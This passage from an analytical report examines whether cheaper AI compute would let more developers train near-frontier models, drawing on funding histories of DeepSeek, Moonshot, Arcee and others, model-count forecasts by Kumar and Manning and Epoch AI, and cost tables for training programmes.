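Most of the exits probably happened because the cost of keeping up rose much faster than revenue. Job offers from large companies then determined when and how each start-up left. Companies have reason to blame high costs rather than weak models or poor management, but the revenue figures for Aleph Alpha and 01.AI support what their founders said.

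### Arcee's entry near the bottom of the market

Of the companies in the table, Arcee best fits the claim that cheap chips bring in developers. It began planning Trinity Large when H100 rental prices were near their lowest. At 2023 prices, it might not have risked $20 million, nearly half of its funding, on the project.

However, Arcee did not give cheap chips as its reason. Some of its business customers worried about using Chinese models, according to Data Phoenix's *Arcee AI released a 400B parameter open source Llama 4 Maverick challenger*. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* adds that American companies were mostly refining models that others had trained. Meta had also retreated from open frontier models after Llama 4 was poorly received. VentureBeat's *Arcee's U.S.-made open source Trinity Large and 10T-checkpoint offer rare look* names only OpenAI and Arcee as American developers still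 training new open models from scratch, which omits the Allen Institute's Olmo models.

Open-weight models discouraged some developers but encouraged Arcee because the strongest ones came from China. Low compute rents probably helped Arcee act on this existing opportunity.

### When prices and budgets fall together

In March 2025 Lee predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be the only Chinese model makers to survive (Bloomberg, *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, 2025). So far he has been too pessimistic. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax were all still training large models in 2026, even though compute rents had risen. They had found investors willing to fund the training.

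An investment bust could lower developers' budgets along with compute prices, because the same investors' money funds developers and supports demand for chips. In the example below, a developer has $500 million for a whole programme and initially spends 60% of it on compute.

| | Before | Price halves, budget intact | Price halves, budget falls 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $500 million | $500 million | $200 million |
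| Price per chip-hour | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Chip-hours if every part of the budget changes equally | 150 million | 300 million | 120 million |
| Chip-hours if staff, data and other costs stay at $200 million | 150 million | 300 million | none |

If the developer's budget stays the same, it can buy twice as much compute after the price fall. If its budget falls by 60%, it can buy a fifth less compute than before, and only if it also cuts spending on staff and data by 60%. If it keeps its whole team and buys the same data, it has no money left for chips.

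Halving the compute price cuts this programme's cost by 30%, so the programme becomes more affordable only if the developer's budget falls by less than 30%.

A developer that only wants to stay within a tenth of a leader's compute could hold its position if both compute budgets fell by the same percentage. But start-ups that depend on new investment would probably lose a larger share of their budgets than the leaders would.

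### Who pays for second-tier developers now

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for its models through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to Techzine's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek is set to raise 6 billion euros*. The company did not need outside investors for its first three years. In June 2026 it closed its first external funding round at more than $7.4 billion, including about $3 billion from Liang. Outlook Business' *China's AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* takes these figures from The Wall Street Journal.

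DeepSeek then raised another $15 billion by October, nearly double its initial target, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors. The round took longer than other recent AI fundraisings, but it closed in the same month that cloud companies' shares fell sharply. Investors' doubts about AI spending had not yet cut off funding, at least for a well-known developer.

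Moonshot's valuation has risen even faster, growing at least sevenfold since January 2026. That month it was raising money at a valuation of $4.8 billion, after reportedly closing a $500 million round in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases open-source Kimi K2.5 model with 1T parameters* (2026). By October it had closed funding at $50 billion and was planning a stock market listing for early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* still described the $50 billion as a target and put the last completed valuation at $35 billion.

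Z.ai and MiniMax raised money by listing in Hong Kong. A listed company can sell more shares later, but it raises less when its share price is low. Both companies' shares fell in September 2026 after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash, a cheap and capable model, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. A rival's progress can therefore weaken a developer's funding even without a general downturn.

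The leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, have each raised more than $100 billion, far more than DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's second round alone could pay for at least 18 programmes at the near-frontier compute threshold, if each cost the $328 million to $820 million estimated for a compute price of $2 an hour. Access to chips may now limit DeepSeek more than money does. The company still uses Nvidia chips for its most complex training but plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Huawei chips, so a fall in H100 rents would affect only part of its costs.

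### Which funding would survive a bust

Profits from another business are the funding source least dependent on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Alibaba can pay for its models from online shopping and cloud services, and Xiaomi can pay for its MiMo models from phones and cars. Profits from the hedge fund High-Flyer supported DeepSeek, though a hedge fund can lose money in a market crash.

A parent company or corporate backer can play a similar role. The German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group committed €500 million in April 2026, when the Canadian developer Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced they would combine, according to Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). Schwarz's income from shops would continue if AI shares collapsed. But a corporate backer can lose interest, and its money may come with conditions. Schwarz also provides the combined company's cloud infrastructure, according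 to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*, so Cohere may not be free to move to the cheapest chips.

State funding would also continue, at least until the next budget. India and South Korea provide chips or pay for them, so their developers depend less on private investors. China's national AI fund put about $150 million into DeepSeek's first round, or 2% of the total. Two state-owned companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. If private funding ran out, governments could increase their support, though probably not quickly.

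Money that a developer has already raised is safe from a bust if investors cannot withdraw it. Most outside investors in DeepSeek's first round agreed to leave their money in for five years and received no voting rights. DeepSeek could use that money to rent cheaper chips during a bust, and Moonshot could do the same with its unspent cash. A bust could still delay both companies' stock market listings.

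A bust would therefore help established developers with cash more than start-ups looking for their first investors. After paying for Trinity Large, Arcee had less than $30 million left of the money it had raised by January 2026. That would pay for one more programme at the same cost before the company needed new investors.

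## How many more developers a price fall would add

Few developers publish their budgets, so nobody can directly count how many more could afford a large training run if compute prices fell. Forecasts of how many large models developers will train give an indirect estimate, because the size of a training run shows roughly what its developer could afford.

### A forecast of model counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed various training compute thresholds by the end of 2028, to show governments how many models each threshold would cover. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

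The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI. The compute used to train the models in Epoch AI's database grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a projection written for the AI 2027 project was for growth of 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for an average of 4.1-fold a year. They acknowledge that this weighting is subjective.

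They then assume that developers use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, serving users and other work.

The last step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of all training compute, and models between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest model's size used 8.6%. Earlier years followed a similar pattern, and Kumar and Manning assume it will continue. The largest model's share of the total varied a lot from year to year, so they draw it at random from between 5% and 50%. Their program then fills each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute for that range runs out. They run the simulation 1,000 times.

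The table gives median results, with 90% intervals in brackets. The two middle columns include every model released by the end of the year, and the last column includes only that year's releases.

| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
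| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

As compute gets cheaper, the number of models above a fixed compute threshold rises steeply, while the number near the largest run hardly changes. The second number is stable because the method holds each share of total compute fixed. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of a year's training compute, and all the models within a factor of ten of it together take 90%. If those models use on average 39% as much compute as the largest run, there is room for 90 ÷ (16 × 0.39) ≈ 14 of them. If cheaper chips double the total, the largest run doubles too, so the count stays at about 14.

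The count would fall if the largest runs used a growing share of the total. This could happen, since Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold. If the largest run's share doubled from 16% to 32%, only about seven models would fit within a factor of ten of it. It is unclear whether the leaders' runs have kept growing that fast since Grok 4.

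The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP is also sensitive to how much compute goes to smaller models. In one test, Kumar and Manning assumed that smaller models would get considerably more than their historical share of compute. The median forecast for the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only from 81 to 113 above 10²⁶.

### How the forecast compares with actual counts

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. This is weaker support than it seems, because they took the method's main settings from the same years. The intervals are also wide. For 2021, the interval is 5 to 34 models within a factor of ten of the largest, with a median of 9, and the actual number was 19.

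In a stricter test of its forecasting method, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict how many models would pass each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. Its predictions were off by five models on average, and by 8.5 when it used only data up to 2019.

The most recent full count is from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 models were probably below that threshold, but Epoch AI could not rule out that they were above it. The count of 33 is close to halfway between Kumar and Manning's medians of 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025.

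Fewer near-frontier models are known than were forecast. Epoch AI has published compute estimates of at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute, for six models released in 2025: Grok 3, Grok 4, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The forecast was 14, with an interval of 7 to 25. The true number is probably higher than six, because models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have no compute estimate.

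The forecast for 2026 is even harder to check because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in the first half of the year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the coming months. This expectation fits the forecast's median of 32 new models in 2026, but it is not a count.

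### How many developers are behind the models

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from only 12 developers. OpenAI has eight, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai and Inflection have two each, and ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco have one each. Inflection has since stopped trying to build ever larger models, and Meta's second model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was still in training when Epoch AI made the list.

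Counting developers by capability gives a different group. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on which GPT-5 has 150. To be within a year of the frontier in June 2026, a developer needed a model that scored about 147, the score of OpenAI's o3, which was one of the best models of spring 2025. Subtracting a year of progress from the top score gives the same threshold, since the best models in June 2026 scored 161 and Epoch AI finds that the top score rises by about 14 points a year.

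| Definition | Date | Developers | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Mid-2025 | 12 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco |
| At least a tenth of Grok 4's compute | August 2025 | 5 | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Score of at least 147 | June 2026 | at least 9 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek |
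| Score of at least 150 | June 2026 | at least 7 | The same, without xAI and DeepSeek |

The exact numbers depend on close cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls 0.3 points short of the 150 mark, but its 90% interval runs from 147 to 157. Google and Meta only just reach a tenth of Grok 4's compute, Google with its 2023 model Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta with the unfinished Behemoth.

Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek meet the capability standard, although none had a model on the mid-2025 compute list. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146.6 in December 2025, nearly the same as Grok 4, with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated training compute.

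### What a lower cost would add

Kumar and Manning's results also allow a rough estimate of how many models a fall in costs would add. They did not make this estimate themselves, and it depends on several further assumptions.

In their forecast, compute is spread almost in proportion to model size. Models between a hundredth and a tenth of the largest run's size get about a tenth as much compute in total as the models above them. But they are also about a tenth as large, so there are about as many of them. The same applies to each tenfold range further down. With about 15 models a year in each range, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the number added by a lower cost is:

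models added per year = 15 × log₁₀(old cost ÷ new cost)

If the cost of reaching a fixed target halves, developers that could afford only half the necessary compute can now reach it. This adds 15 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 4.5 models a year. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency, roughly a year's progress on a cautious estimate, adds about 7. Both together cut the cost to a sixth and add about 12. If the target rises with the leader's compute, and the leader spends the same savings on a larger run, no models are added.

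The estimate assumes that:

- every developer keeps its budget and spends the savings on a larger run;
- all of them can get enough connected chips and know how to use them;
- no developer decides to stop training because free open-weight models have improved;
- staff and data costs fall as much as compute costs do.

The figure of 15 models per range is uncertain. With Kumar and Manning's widest interval for these years, 6 to 35 models, halving the cost would add between 2 and 11. A month later, Epoch AI used the same database, which it maintains, to forecast fewer models near the frontier. It expects the number to grow by 11% a year to reach 11 in 2030, which implies about seven in 2026. Halving the cost would then add only two models. Epoch AI's forecast is also very uncertain, with three models near the largest run in its low scenario for 2030 and 56 in its high scenario.

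The tenfold ranges may not hold equal numbers of models. In 2023 models were spread fairly evenly near the top, with five at least about a third the size of the largest, six between a third and a tenth of its size, and six between a tenth and about a thirtieth. In 2021 the same ranges held 4, 15 and 8 models. Further down, the database omits many models because they are not notable enough. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2025 but considered only 156 notable. A price fall could therefore add far more models at a low target than this estimate suggests, although they would be far from the frontier.

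A price fall would add fewer developers than models. The 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have an average of 2.75 models each, or about 1.6 without OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. At those ratios, 4.5 more models would mean two or three more developers, and 12 more models would mean four to eight. These numbers would be lower because some of the new models would come from developers that already have one above the line. But the list covers more than two years, and a developer releases fewer models in a single year, which would raise the numbers.

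### Which known budgets would be enough

The same question can be approached by comparing the costs of an example training run with actual budgets. At 35% utilisation, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu's figures imply that R&D compute costs between 4.4 times (MiniMax) and 10.4 times (OpenAI) as much as the final runs, so it would cost $70 million to $166 million in this example. The table adds staff, data and other costs, assuming that they are 40% of the total when compute costs $2 an hour and stay the same at other compute prices. The first row uses the estimated December 2026 price.

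| Price per H100-hour | Final run | R&D compute | Staff, data and other costs | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.75 | $22 million | $97–229 million | $47–111 million | $144–340 million |
| $2.00 | $16 million | $70–166 million | $47–111 million | $117–277 million |
| $1.00 | $8 million | $35–83 million | $47–111 million | $82–194 million |
| $0.50 | $4 million | $18–42 million | $47–111 million | $65–153 million |

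When compute is $0.50 an hour, more than 70% of the total cost is staff, data and other expenses, so a further fall in the compute price would save very little.

Only three developers' R&D compute budgets are known well enough for a comparison. The next table shows what each would need for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and for one of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Grok 4's compute. These amounts apply if each company keeps its own ratio of R&D compute to final runs and spends a whole year's budget on one model. Amounts the company could afford are in bold.

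| Developer | R&D compute budget for a year | Needed for 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 | Needed for 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at $2 | At $1 | At $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | **$166 million** | **$832 million** | **$416 million** | **$208 million** |
| Z.ai (2024–25) | $216 million | **$130 million** | $648 million | $324 million | **$162 million** |
| MiniMax (2024–25) | $141 million | **$70 million** | $352 million | $176 million | **$88 million** |

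A lower price adds none of these companies at 10²⁵ FLOP, because all three could already afford that at $2. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, halving the price to $1 still adds none. A fall to $0.50 adds both Z.ai and MiniMax, but that price probably wouldn't last.

Arcee is the best-documented developer with a much smaller budget. Its $20 million is less than a third of the cost of the cheapest programme in the table, even at $0.50 an hour. But if a programme costs two to three times as much as its largest pre-training run, as Arcee's did, one with a 10²⁵ FLOP run would cost $32 million to $48 million at $2 an hour and $18 million to $26 million at $0.50. Arcee could therefore just about afford it at $0.50 if it reached 35% utilisation. At the roughly 10% it achieved, the final run alone would take 28 million chip-hours and cost $14 million at that price, leaving only $6 million for everything else.

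These few budgets show how uneven the effect of a price fall can be. Many developers might have unpublished budgets between Arcee's $20 million and MiniMax's $141 million. The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax are also more than a year old.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table uses the formula for added models to show the effect of each change separately. The middle column assumes that all costs change in proportion, as in the estimate of 4.5 models for a halved cost. The last column assumes that 40% of the programme cost is for staff, data and other items that don't get cheaper, which is more realistic for a newcomer that has to build a team.

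| Change | Models added per year, all costs in proportion | Models added per year, other costs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute price halves | +4.5 | +2.3 |
| Compute price falls to a quarter | +9.0 | +3.9 |
| Efficiency rises 1.57-fold | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Efficiency rises threefold | +7.2 | +3.3 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold | +15 | +5.1 |
| Price halves and efficiency rises threefold | +12 | +4.5 |
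| R&D multiplier falls from 10.4 to 4.4 | +5.6 | +2.8 |
| All budgets fall by 60% | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Target rises fivefold | −10 | −8.0 |

The result depends most on the choice of target. If the target stays fixed, halving the price and tripling efficiency together add 12 models a year, or 4.5 if other costs don't fall. But if the target rises fivefold over the same period, as the largest training runs have done each year, the gain shrinks to about one model a year, whether or not other costs fall.

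Efficiency comes next, because estimates of one year's progress range from 1.57-fold to tenfold or more. In the middle column, the difference between those two rates is 12 models a year, nearly three times the effect of halving the price. Efficiency also improves every year, unlike a one-time price shock.

A 60% budget cut, which might happen in an investment bust, removes more models than halving the price adds, even in the middle column.

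Copying from the leaders could have a similar effect to a price fall. A developer that cut its ratio of R&D compute to final-run compute from OpenAI's level to MiniMax's would save slightly more than it would from a halved price, though it is unclear whether followers can do this.

Epoch AI found a similar ranking when it varied the inputs to its own forecast one at a time. The forecast for models above 10²⁶ FLOP at first depended most on how many models were close in size to the largest training run. In later years it depended more on the total number of models and how compute was distributed among them. Computing performance per dollar of hardware had so little effect that Epoch AI called it unimportant. Its plausible values for investment in the largest run in 2030 spanned a factor of about 300, compared with between 3 and 10 each for hardware performance and the length of training runs.
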